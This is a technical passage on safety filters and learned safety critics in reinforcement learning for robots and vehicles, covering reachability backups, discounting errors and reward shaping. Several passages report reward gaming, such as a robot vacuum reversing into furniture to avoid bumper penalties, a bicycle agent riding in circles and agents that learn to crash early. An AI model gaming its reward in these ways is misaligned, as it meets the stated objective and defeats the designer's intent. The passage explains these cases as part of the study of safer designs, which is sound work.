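The most direct test of consistency used a mass moving along a line. It had to stay within 2 metres of the centre and below 3 metres per second, and it could accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared. The true border of the safe set can be calculated from the mass's stopping distance, which is 1 metre at 2 metres per second, for example. All the states with learned values above 0 were inside the true safe set. Raising the threshold to 90 marked a smaller set, as expected, because this reward gives higher values to states deeper inside.

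The main comparison used a simulated car that drives at 1.2 metres per second and can only steer. It had to stay inside a square 4 metres wide and out of a circle of radius 1 metre in the middle. The goal was in one corner, and the shortest route to it went through the circle. Sue and colleagues trained every method ten times and counted a test run as safe if it ran its full length without a violation.

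| Method | Average return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Lagrangian relaxation | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty in the task reward | −2.1 | 100% |
| Task policy with the safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods that were always safe. Its lead over Lagrangian relaxation is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The table doesn't include the same filter trained with a fixed penalty, so the advantage may come from having a filter at all rather than from the growing penalty.

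The threshold in that test was 67.38, although in theory it should be 0. The search for it, as Choudhary describes it, starts from a random state with a positive value and runs the safety policy from there. If the system survives the whole run, the search moves to a state with a lower value, and if it fails, to one with a higher value. The steps get smaller each time the outcome changes. Because the learned values aren't smooth, the search can get stuck, so the experimenters repeated it from several starting points and kept the highest threshold.

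A threshold this far above 0 suggests that the learned safety policy still failed from some states with clearly positive values. The filter was safe mainly because its threshold was chosen using trial runs, rather than because of the proof. Higher thresholds made the car safer but lowered its return.

The same filter also worked with task policies it hadn't trained alongside. It kept every run safe with two of them and with completely random actions, and 98.8% of runs safe with a policy trained by PPO, another standard algorithm. Sue and colleagues attribute the failures to randomness in the safety policy's actions.

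The hardware test used a soft silicone limb with four wire coils that contract when an electric current heats them. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical during a fixed sequence of commands that would have swung it around a larger diamond. The experimenters trained the safety policy in an approximate simulator. On the real limb, the policy needed a threshold of 90 to stay inside the limit, which made it very cautious. Choudhary also reports the average time before the limb reached the unsafe region, over five trials at each of several thresholds. Higher thresholds lengthened that time, so at some settings the filter only delayed the failure.

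### States that look the same

The limb's trouble may be partly that its state was incomplete. The policy's inputs included the limb's angles and how fast they were changing, but not the temperature of the coils, which cool slowly. A limb bent at 25 degrees with cold coils is safe, while one at the same angle with hot coils may keep bending past 30 degrees whatever the policy does. If the inputs are the same in both cases, both get the same value, and no threshold can accept one and reject the other.

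Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A robot arm tilted the bottle, and spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. Before each movement, a learned model predicted the probability of a spill, and a filter stopped the arm if the probability was too high. One version of the model used only a camera, which showed spills but not the rice inside the bottle. The other also used a touch sensor in the gripper.

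With a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch made that mistake only once. Kim and colleagues then lowered each filter's threshold to a level expected to let through about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, both filters let through 14%. With an empty bottle, which is always safe to tilt, the filter with touch allowed 60% of movements and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. The stricter threshold made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but it also refused most of the harmless movements.

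### Harm that the failure set leaves out

Consistency is relative to the failure set the designer declared. If that set omits a kind of harm, the correct values mark harmful states as safe, and more accurate learning reproduces this mistake more closely. A larger penalty or a wider gap at the border doesn't help, because neither changes which states are declared failures.

*Specification gaming examples in AI*, a collection of cases in which a system met its stated objective but not the designer's intent, includes a Roomba robot vacuum connected to a neural network. The network was rewarded for speed and penalized when the robot hit its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because the robot had no bumpers at the back. Only a pressed bumper counted as a failure, so the robot could reverse into furniture without penalty.

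Kim and colleagues produced a similar failure under controlled conditions. A simulated vehicle heated up on a hot plate, cooled down elsewhere, and failed if it got too hot. In the camera images, the burn became visible only after the vehicle had left the plate. The training labels were based on the true temperature, but a model that saw only these images couldn't recognise overheating before the burn appeared, so in practice its failure set included only states where the vehicle looked burnt. The safety policy trained on this model stopped the vehicle on the hot plate and left it there, so no burn ever came into view. A policy trained on both camera and infrared images drove the vehicle off the plate before it overheated.

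A repeat of the experiment used a real robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C, and the safety filter was supposed to lift the pan in time. The filter with an infrared camera lifted it in all 20 of its trials, while the filter with an ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. On average, the filter with the ordinary camera overruled the task policy before the wax reached the limit, but its replacement action usually left the pan where it was.

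A third filter also used only the ordinary camera when deployed, but its model had been trained to predict the infrared images too. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary. The reward scheme and threshold were the same for all three filters, so the improvement came from what the model had learned about heat.

Simple accuracy understates how poorly the classifier using the ordinary camera performed. It labelled 87% of moments correctly as safe or unsafe, against 97% with infrared. But most moments were safe, so always answering "safe" would also have scored well. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, the ordinary camera's score fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while the infrared score was 98%.

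The designers in the wax experiment at least had the right labels. *AnySafe* (2025) describes filters of this kind as learning from labels for visible failures, and such labels leave out invisible harm. Its own method lets the user change the failure set while the robot is running by supplying an image of what to avoid. The filter then treats any state that is similar enough as a failure. This makes a mistake in the failure set easier to correct once someone has noticed it, but a pan that overheats without looking different would still be hard to specify with an ordinary photograph.

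## Rewarding the smallest safety margin instead of the sum

Most of the safety rewards so far add up over time, so good steps can offset a bad one. Suppose the reward at each step is a car's distance in metres from the nearest obstacle, negative once the car is inside it. A car that stays 0.3 metres away for 100 steps collects 30, while one that stays 1 metre away for 99 steps and then drives half a metre into a wall collects 98.5. A crash penalty can correct this ranking only if it outweighs the extra reward from the other steps.

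Scoring each drive by its smallest distance ranks them correctly without a penalty, because the first drive scores 0.3 and the second −0.5. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) call additive payoffs "unsuitable for reasoning about safety" and train on the minimum instead.

### The closest approach on the best trajectory

The idea of rewarding the smallest safety margin comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. The safety margin g is a function of the state that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system reaches from state s onwards if it acts to make that minimum as large as possible.

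In the toy example of a car driving towards a wall, the margin can be the number of cells to the wall minus a half, which is negative only at the wall. From six cells away at speed 3, full braking stops the car three cells short, so the value is 2.5. From three cells away at the same speed, the car hits the wall whatever the driver does, so the value is −0.5.

That value would still be −0.5 if the crash were a thousand steps away, whereas discounting would shrink a penalty that distant to almost nothing. Values approach 0 near the border of the safe set, since a car that brakes a centimetre too late ends up only about a centimetre past the curb. But if a learned value is off by at most 5 centimetres, its sign can be wrong only for states from which the best possible drive clears or overshoots the curb by at most 5 centimetres.

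The definition extends to systems with disturbances such as gusts of wind. The value is then the smallest margin that the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance, as in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Engineers traditionally compute V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables need ten billion cells. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at about five variables. Fisac and colleagues used reinforcement learning to exceed this limit. They checked values from Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

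### What the margin must satisfy

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, state the usual conditions on the margin:

- The sign must be correct everywhere. The sign of the value says whether the system can avoid failure, and it can do so only if the sign of the margin says whether the system has failed.
- The margin must stay between −M and M for some finite M. The values then stay in the same range, and the convergence proof applies.
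- The margin must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. This keeps the value function continuous, so that a network can fill in values between the states it has seen.

The last condition also limits how much the margin can change between time steps. If the margin is the distance to a fixed obstacle, the car's top speed is 10 metres per second and a step lasts 0.05 seconds, the margin can't change by more than half a metre per step. A car that is more than half a metre from the obstacle at every step therefore can't have hit it in between. A margin of +1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it has the right sign and is bounded, but it jumps at the edge, so a positive margin at every step doesn't rule out a collision between steps.

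The safety margin is usually the signed distance to the edge of the failure set. This distance has the right sign and is Lipschitz continuous, but it can grow without limit. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) clips it at −L and L. El-Hajj and colleagues instead pass a squared distance through a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. They also assume that the failure set stays fixed, so the position of any moving obstacle must be part of the state.

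A system with several limits needs one margin that covers them all. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, combined two for a car swerving on a slippery road, namely the gap to the obstacle and the car's resistance to spinning. These have different units, so they divided each by a positive constant, which leaves its sign unchanged, and then took a smooth version of the worse of the two:

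h = (1/κ) · ln(e^(κh₁) + e^(κh₂))

Here positive numbers mean danger, the reverse of the convention above, and κ controls how closely the formula follows the maximum. The result is always larger than the true maximum, by up to ln 2/κ. At κ = 10, a car that meets both limits with 0.05 to spare has h = 0.02 and counts as unsafe. The smoothing therefore makes the failure set slightly larger, which errs on the side of caution.

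### Adding a discount

Without discounting, the value satisfies

V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)}

where the maximum is over the next states that the available actions lead to. Like the undiscounted backups described earlier, this one isn't a contraction and has false solutions. Akametalu and colleagues point out that if the margins lie between −L and L, any constant below −L solves the equation. With margins between −1 and 1, for example, a critic that gives every state a value of −2 will never change its mind, because min{g(s), −2} is always −2. Starting from V = g avoids the problem in exact computation, but a contraction would let the learner start from any estimate.

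Fisac and colleagues obtain one by mixing in the current margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ · min{g(s), max V(s′)}

*λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode stops immediately and the current margin is the final score. The old estimate of V appears only in the term multiplied by γ, so this backup is a contraction by the usual argument.

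The discount also introduces an error. Suppose a system is in state A, where the margin is 1, and whatever it does, it moves to state B, where the margin is −0.1 for ever. The true value of both states is −0.1. The discounted backup gives B the correct value, but for A it gives

V(A) = (1 − γ) · 1 + γ · (−0.1) = 1 − 1.1γ

At γ = 0.99 this is −0.089, which correctly marks A as irrecoverable. At γ = 0.9 it is +0.01, so A looks safe although failure is one step away and unavoidable.

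The discounted value is never below the true one, because the backup replaces part of the minimum with the current margin, which is never smaller than the minimum. Every safe state therefore keeps a value of at least 0, but so do some irrecoverable states.

Along any trajectory on which the margin only falls, the discounted value equals

(1 − γ)(g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …)

which is an ordinary discounted sum, scaled so that its weights add up to 1. On the way into a failure, then, good steps can still pay for the bad one. What the minimum prevents is payment afterwards. If state B lasted one step and the margin then returned to 1 for ever, the scaled sum for A at γ = 0.99 would be 0.989. The backup of Fisac and colleagues would still give −0.089.

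The size of the error depends on how negative the margin becomes inside the failure set. If the margin stays at 1 for k steps and then drops to −d for ever, the first state has a value of 1 − γ^k(1 + d). It looks safe once k is large enough:

| γ | Looks safe from this many steps before failure, if the margin drops to −0.1 | The same, if it drops to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 |
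| 0.999 | 96 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 954 | 6,932 |

The depth d has the same role as the penalty size in earlier sections. Multiplying only the negative margins by ten leaves the failure set and the true safe set unchanged, but at γ = 0.99 it lets the critic detect an unavoidable failure about seven times as far ahead. These figures assume the margin does not shrink before the drop. The error is smaller if the margin is a distance that shrinks steadily as the system approaches failure.

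Another remedy is to raise the threshold. If no margin exceeds L, every state from which failure within k steps is unavoidable has a value below L(1 − γ^k). With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, a threshold of 0.096 therefore rejects every state from which failure is unavoidable within 10 steps, and a threshold of 0.634 rejects every state from which it is unavoidable within 100. However, the higher threshold also rejects a robot that could stay 0.3 clear of every obstacle forever. Castellano and colleagues dropped the discount and used a critic with only two values because of this kind of cautious threshold.

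The error can carry over into whatever uses the critic. Jiang and colleagues used the discounted backup to learn the values of their combined margin from recordings of extreme driving, then turned those values into a cost for training a second policy. The cost is 0 for every state that the critic rates as safe and rises to 1 beyond the border. If discounting makes the critic rate an irrecoverable state as safe, the second policy receives a cost of 0 for entering it. They did, though, give extra weight in training to states with values near 0, where mistakes matter most. In simulation and on a real vehicle, their method reached the goal more often than the baselines and kept larger safety margins.

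### Raising the discount factor during training

As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true one, but contraction becomes weaker. Halving the error can take about 693,000 rounds of backups at γ = 0.999999, compared with 69 at γ = 0.99.

Hsu and colleagues therefore raised γ gradually in some of their experiments. They started it at 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 after every 5% of training, until γ reached its cap of 0.999999 at 90% of training. Early on, the target for each state depends heavily on its own margin, which is already known. Each later stage starts from values that are nearly right for a slightly shorter horizon, so it has less to correct than training from scratch would. When they started γ at 0.99 instead, learning was extremely slow and the network never approximated the values well. On their larger problems, they also trained the network to reproduce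 the margins before starting backups.

A fixed time limit removes the need for a discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards from the final step, so each value depends on values already computed. A positive value then means only that the system can avoid failure until the time limit, so a car that will hit a wall just after the limit still counts as safe.

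### A discount that preserves the sign

El-Hajj and colleagues discount the future margin itself. Their proofs concern reaching a set, but they note that the same results hold for avoiding one if the controller maximises instead of minimising. In discrete time, the backup for avoidance is then

V(s) = min{g(s), γ · max V(s′)}

In the two-state example, B keeps its value of −0.1, and A gets min{1, −0.1γ}, which is −0.09 at γ = 0.9. A's value is negative for every γ above 0, because −0.1γ is negative. The backup is still a contraction because it multiplies the estimate of the next value by γ.

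Akametalu and colleagues had considered and rejected this way of discounting. Discounting is supposed to make distant events matter less, but multiplying a positive margin by γ^t shrinks it over time, which makes it more likely to be the minimum. They instead subtracted L from every margin so that none was positive, discounted the results, took the minimum and added L back. In the two-state example with L = 1, this gives 1 − 1.1γ, the same value as the backup of Fisac and colleagues, so state A looks safe again at γ = 0.9.

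Their objection does point to a real drawback of preserving the sign, which is that every safe state has a value of exactly 0, however far it is from danger. Suppose the highest value of any state were some positive number v. The backup makes every value at most γ times the value of some next state, so no value could exceed γv, which is less than v. No state can therefore have a positive value. A safe state can't have a negative value either, because the robot can keep every margin at 0 or above from there.

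At γ = 0.99, the two backups give these values for a system whose margin is 1 until it drops to −0.1 for ever:

| State | Backup of Fisac and colleagues | Backup of El-Hajj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step before failure | −0.089 | −0.099 |
| 10 steps before failure | +0.005 | −0.090 |
| 100 steps before failure | +0.597 | −0.037 |
| 500 steps before failure | +0.993 | −0.0007 |
| Safe, with a margin of 0.3 for ever | +0.3 | 0 |

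At this discount factor, Fisac and colleagues' backup gives a state 100 steps from certain failure a higher value than the safe state, so its values aren't consistent with the safe set. El-Hajj and colleagues' backup gives consistent values, but it shares the weakness of the penalty-only reward from the previous section, because irrecoverable states far from failure have values very close to 0, the value of safe states. If the network's errors are at most 0.01 in either direction, it can reliably separate safe states from irrecoverable ones only within 160 steps of failure.

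El-Hajj and colleagues mark the states that can reach the set by V ≤ 0 in one place and by V < 0 in another. Only the strict inequality is correct here. With no time limit, states that never meet the set also have a value of 0, so using V ≤ 0 for avoidance would label every state as unsafe.

They tested the avoidance version on a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second, can only steer, and has to stay out of a circle of radius 0.5. The training method knew the car's dynamics and simulated every available steering command from each sampled state, so it was closer to classical dynamic programming than to trial-and-error learning. Training took 200,000 updates of 16,384 states each. They list a discount factor of 0.951, but their time step and discount rate give 0.905. In their plots, the learned border is close to the one from a standard grid solver without discounting.

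That agreement required an accurate network. Their formula gives a margin of only −0.025 at the centre of the circle and nearly 1 far away, so no irrecoverable state can have a value below −0.025. El-Hajj and colleagues prove convergence for exact backups and for increasingly fine discrete versions of them, but not for neural networks, where they leave the question open.

### Going back to a sum without positive rewards

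The same group at Delft University of Technology also developed a version that adds up over time. In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026), the system receives a running cost h, which is 0 outside the set of interest and negative inside it. For avoidance, the backup is

V(s) = h(s) + γ · max V(s′)

This is the ordinary Bellman backup with h as the reward, so any standard algorithm can use it. Summing rewards misrepresents safety when good steps can offset bad ones, but here no step has a positive reward. In effect, this is the penalty-only reward again, applied at every step inside the failure set, with a penalty that can vary with depth.

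If h stays at −0.1 forever after the failure, the running-cost value k steps earlier is −0.1γ^k/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times as large as the value from the sign-preserving backup, although the network has to fit a range 100 times as wide. If the system spends only one step in the failure set, the two values are the same. The running cost therefore measures how long a failure lasts as well as how bad it is. Once a robot has gone as deep into the failure set as it will go, getting out still lowers the running cost but doesn't change the minimum.

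Solanki and colleagues had trouble drawing the border from these values on a grid of 501 by 501 states. The value is 0 everywhere outside the reachable set, so they call the zero level "numerically degenerate". They had to draw the border from a solution based on the minimum instead, and they confirmed that all the running-cost values inside it were negative.

They also trained a network on a task in which the controller pushes a mass left or right to reach a target, and compared it with a grid solution of the same discounted problem. The average error was 0.0215 and the largest was 0.1006. In an avoidance problem, an error as large as the maximum could give a safe state a value of about −0.1, or make a state whose true value is −0.1 look safe. A higher discount rate made the training error fall faster, but it also pushes the values of distant failures closer to 0.

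### Adding a target makes the error cautious

Hsu and colleagues change the question from whether the system can avoid failure for ever to whether it can reach a target without failing first. Besides the safety margin g, they use a target margin ℓ. With signs chosen so that ℓ is positive inside the target and negative outside it, their discounted backup is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · min{ℓ(s), g(s)} + γ · min{g(s), max{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}}

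The first term again covers an episode that stops immediately. Stopping early hurts a system that hasn't reached the target yet, because it can no longer succeed. In the backup for safety alone, stopping early instead helps a system that is bound to fail, because the episode ends before the failure.

Suppose the safety margin is always 1, and the target margin is −1 now and 0.1 from the next step on. The current state's discounted value is then 1.1γ − 1. At γ = 0.99 this is +0.089, which has the correct sign. At γ = 0.9 it is −0.01, so the critic classifies the state as failing even though the system would succeed from it. These are the earlier example's numbers with the signs reversed, and here the error reduces performance instead of causing a crash.

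Hsu and colleagues prove that for any γ below 1, every state the exact discounted values accept can reach the target safely. Raising γ adds states to the accepted set without removing any, and under mild conditions this set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1.

The guarantee ends when the system reaches the target. A car that reaches the target and then can't avoid a wall still counts as a success. For a safety policy, the designer should choose a target where the system can remain safe forever, such as a standstill at the side of the road. The critic will then reject states that are currently safe but have no route to such a target.

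### How well the reach-avoid critic worked

One experiment compared this backup with an ordinary sum of rewards. A simulated particle moved upwards at constant speed, and the agent could only steer it left, right or straight ahead. The particle had to reach a box without touching obstacles or leaving the area. In the sum version, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the box and a penalty for failing. The experimenters trained each version 50 times and tested it from 1,281 starting positions.

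With a penalty of 1, training on the sum produced a reasonable policy, though its paths often passed close to the obstacles. The reach-avoid version, which had no penalty to tune, ended with a higher success rate and kept its paths further from the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy trained on the sum learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid version.

In a second layout with two thin obstacles, the sum-based policy failed from many positions below them, even when collisions ended the run. The reach-avoid policy was correct almost everywhere. However, the sum-based policy used a discount factor of 0.95 and the reach-avoid policy used 0.9999. At 0.95, a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.6% of its value, so part of the difference may come from the discount.

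On harder tasks, Hsu and colleagues ran the learned policy from each starting state and compared the outcome with the network's prediction. A false success is a state where the network predicted success but the policy failed.

| Task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that can turn sharply | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns less sharply | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
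| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Car trying to reach a target past a pursuer | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

With exact values and the best policy, the first column of percentages would be zero, because discounting errs on the side of caution. The network's errors can go either way, and false successes were more common than false failures in all four tasks.

Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle". Before the system takes an action, a simulator runs the learned policy forward from the state the action leads to. If the simulated run succeeds, the system may take the action. Otherwise, the learned policy takes over. For the two single cars, this check brought the false-success rate to zero by construction, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. The check needs an accurate simulator that is fast enough to run during operation.

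It also requires knowing what everyone else will do. In the pursuit task, the simulated run uses one learned policy against another, and the learned pursuer may be a poor one. To check this, the experimenters tried all 59,049 sequences of ten moves for the pursuer, each move lasting five time steps, and sometimes continued with a second round. In 33% of the sampled cases where the first car had beaten the learned pursuer, some other sequence of pursuer moves stopped the first car from winning.

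## Shaping terms, survival bonuses and early termination

A safety margin gives the learner information at every step, while a bare penalty gives none until the system fails. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with every value at 0 and updates one step at a time. The first crash changes the value of only the last action before it, so an action 20 steps before the wall can't get a negative value until the agent has crashed at least 20 times. It usually takes far more crashes, because a state has the value of its best action, so its value turns negative only after the agent has tried every action there and each has led to failure.

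Designers therefore add dense terms, which are rewards that change long before a failure. This is called shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an analysis by Laud and DeJong (2003) that measures the benefit of shaping by the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward. Shaping speeds up learning by reducing that number, but it can also change which policy is best, and the agent may then learn to go in circles, stand still or crash early.

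### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

One form of shaping avoids this problem. The designer picks any bounded function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from state s to state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

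[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps the sum is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first part shrinks to 0 as T grows, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The return from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) in every run, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. For the same reason, each Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so the best action doesn't change.

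Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some system, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the system to be sure the reward is harmless.

In the toy car example, a designer might set the potential to −1 wherever a rough braking formula predicts a crash, and to 0 elsewhere, including at the wall. From six cells away at speed 3, coasting leads to (3, 3) and immediately earns 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. Braking leads to (4, 2) and earns 0. The agent can tell the two actions apart on its first try, without hitting the wall. An incorrect braking formula may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

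However, shaping does change the values, which matters for a safety filter. The doomed state (3, 3) had a value of −0.9, and with shaping it has −0.9 − (−1) = +0.1. The safe state (6, 3) keeps its value of 0, so the filter would now rate the doomed state as the safer of the two. If Φ equals the true value function, every state has a shaped value of exactly 0, and the filter can't distinguish safe states from doomed ones. A designer who trains a safety critic with shaping has to add Φ(s) back to the critic's values before comparing them with a threshold.

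*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) instead of 0. Bahrpeyma adds that the two learners behave identically only if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, and that the result doesn't automatically extend to neural networks. For a learner that stores its values in a table, the potential is therefore an initial guess at those values that experience can correct.

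### Paying for progress but not charging for retreat

In the best-known shaping failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). They rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

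If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each metre of progress and no penalty for moving away, it can collect 5 every time it moves 5 metres nearer the goal and 5 metres back. With the potential Φ = −(distance to the goal), moving back cancels the reward for moving nearer, except that discounting can leave a small gain or loss on a single loop. As Bahrpeyma points out, the total shaping reward over the whole run is the same for every policy, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

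Designers still use one-sided progress rewards. Hao gave the simulated arm a reward of 1 per metre of progress towards its goal and no extra penalty for retreating. The arm could not gain reward by looping, because every step also carried a penalty of 0.05. A step back and a step forward together incurred a penalty of 0.1, which is more than the progress reward for one step at the arm's top speed. The progress reward also turned out to be unnecessary. At the original pillar size, 94.3% of runs reached the goal without a collision when the progress reward was included, compared with 93.7% when it was removed.

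An agent can exploit a reward even if it penalizes movement in the wrong direction. One term in Haque and colleagues' reward is the cosine of the angle between a movement and the direction away from the nearest obstacle, so it depends on the movement's direction but not its length. An agent that retreated in five small steps and returned in one large one would gain about 5 and lose 1. Their robot could not do this because it made only three decisions per run, each about a different part of its path. In a task with hundreds of steps, the same term could reward an agent for rocking back and forth.

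### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof relies on the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) going to 0. If the episode ends at step T, the term stays in the return, and it can differ between a run that ends at the goal and one that ends in a crash. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that this can change the solution the learner converges to. The usual remedy is to set Φ to 0 in every state that ends an episode.

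If the designer doesn't do this, the potential changes the penalty. Suppose entering the failure set costs p and ends the episode. The agent also receives γΦ(failure) on that step, so the effective penalty is

p − γΦ(failure)

The same potential does no harm if the failed system stays frozen in place and the episode continues. The system then receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(failure) at every later step, and together these rewards exactly cancel the change. Ending the episode at failure removes them, so the change remains.

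The effect can be large when potentials are very negative near a hazard. Suppose a robot stands next to a hole. Its cell has a potential of −100, all the other safe cells have a potential of 0, falling gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. There is no other reward. The robot received a shaping reward of −99 for moving into this cell from a neighbouring one. The table gives the discounted return for what the robot does next, assuming it stays safe afterwards unless it falls.

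| Next move | Potential of 0 in the hole | Potential of −100 in the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Step back | +100 | +100 |
| Wait one step, then step back | +100 | +100 |
| Fall | +90 | −9 |

With a potential of 0 in the hole, falling is worse than stepping back by exactly the 10 that the designer intended. The fall's large positive reward looks like a mistake, but stepping back returns 100. With a potential of −100 in the hole, falling is worse by 109. The larger penalty may be welcome for a safety policy, but the designer no longer controls its size. If the potential comes from a formula such as −1/d, the penalty has no limit.

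A positive potential at failure is more dangerous. Suppose the potential measures progress and has reached 20 at a wall just in front of the goal. If the program keeps that value when the robot hits the wall, the effective penalty is 10 − 19.8 = −9.8, so the crash earns a reward.

Even with the potential set correctly to 0 in the hole, the learner has to distinguish a value of 90 from a value of 100. An exact table can do this easily, but a neural network with errors of 10% may not, and then the shaping has made the safety signal harder to learn.

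### One potential that hurt and one that helped

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares two potentials in the same task. RECREG is a safety filter with a backup policy trained to minimize the probability of breaking a safety rule. The rules can depend on the past, for example "after entering a marked cell, stay there for one more step". A small automaton, a set of numbered stages with transitions between them, tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule. The backup policy receives a cost of 1 for a violation, and the paper adds γv(q′) − v(q) to this cost, where v(q) is the potential of the current stage q and q′ is the next stage. Because the term is added to a cost, a high potential discourages the agent from entering that stage.

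They tried two ways to choose v:

- The automated scheme computes a value for each stage by repeated backups on the automaton, with a lower discount factor than the agent's. Stages closer to a violation get higher values.
- The cycle-based scheme uses the number of arrows on the shortest path back to the starting stage. A violated rule has no way back, so its potential is infinite.

The task was a gridworld in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. With RECREG, the automated scheme made learning somewhat unstable and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy, while the cycle-based scheme made learning more stable and the agent reached the optimal policy. The schemes differed more with ordinary Q-learning and a fixed penalty for violations, where the automated scheme led to a policy that was as safe as possible but earned no reward, and the cycle-based scheme improved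 both safety and reward.

This is consistent with the theorem, even though both schemes have the potential-based form, because the theorem covers only the best policy under exact values and doesn't guarantee fast or stable learning. RECREG also departs from the theorem's conditions in two ways.

One problem is discounting. RECREG doesn't discount costs before a violation, so that a late violation counts as much as an early one, but the shaping term still contains γ. The shaping terms therefore no longer cancel when summed. At γ = 0.99, each step the agent spends at a stage with potential v lowers its total cost by 0.01v. Stages nearer a violation have higher potentials, so the backup policy gains by lingering there. Both schemes have this problem, so it can't by itself explain why only one of them did harm.

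The other is the infinite potential at a violation. A program has to replace infinity with a finite number, which acts as an additional penalty unless a later shaping reward cancels it. The cycle-based scheme may therefore have helped partly by increasing the penalty for violations, which potential-based shaping isn't supposed to do. Goodall and Belardinelli don't test this. They explain the Q-learning results by saying that small changes in the costs can upset the balance between safety and reward.

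The evidence is also thin. It comes from learning curves on one gridworld, and the description of the rule is inconsistent. The rule's automaton has 22 stages in the ablation but 4 in the list of environments, where a different rule has 22.

Other work confirms that potentials with the same best policy can lead to different learning. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) added a constant to a potential and measurably changed how well shaping worked with deep networks. In theory, the constant only shifts every return from a given starting state by the same amount. But by Wiewiora's equivalence, shifting the potential amounts to starting all the values higher or lower, which probably explains the result because starting values affect which actions an untrained agent tries.

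A designer may also want to improve the potential during training, for example by using the latest version of a safety critic. Bahrpeyma describes how Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to allow this, provided that each move uses the value of Φ(s) from when the agent left s and the value of Φ(s′) from when it arrived at s′. Many algorithms learn repeatedly from stored moves, which makes this rule easy to break. If the program updates Φ(s′) in a stored move but not Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the cancellation, but the learner's reward then changes slightly whenever the potential does.

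### When a crash is the cheapest way out

Most dense terms in practice aren't potential-based. A very common one is a penalty for every step, which encourages the agent to finish quickly. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step, the goal is 20 steps away, and a crash adds a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns −20. If the agent can crash on its first step, crashing returns −1 − 10 = −11. An agent that learns the optimal policy will therefore crash every time, a problem known as the early-termination trap. Some of the published driving rewards discussed earlier have a related fault, because they give a higher return for crashing than for staying parked.

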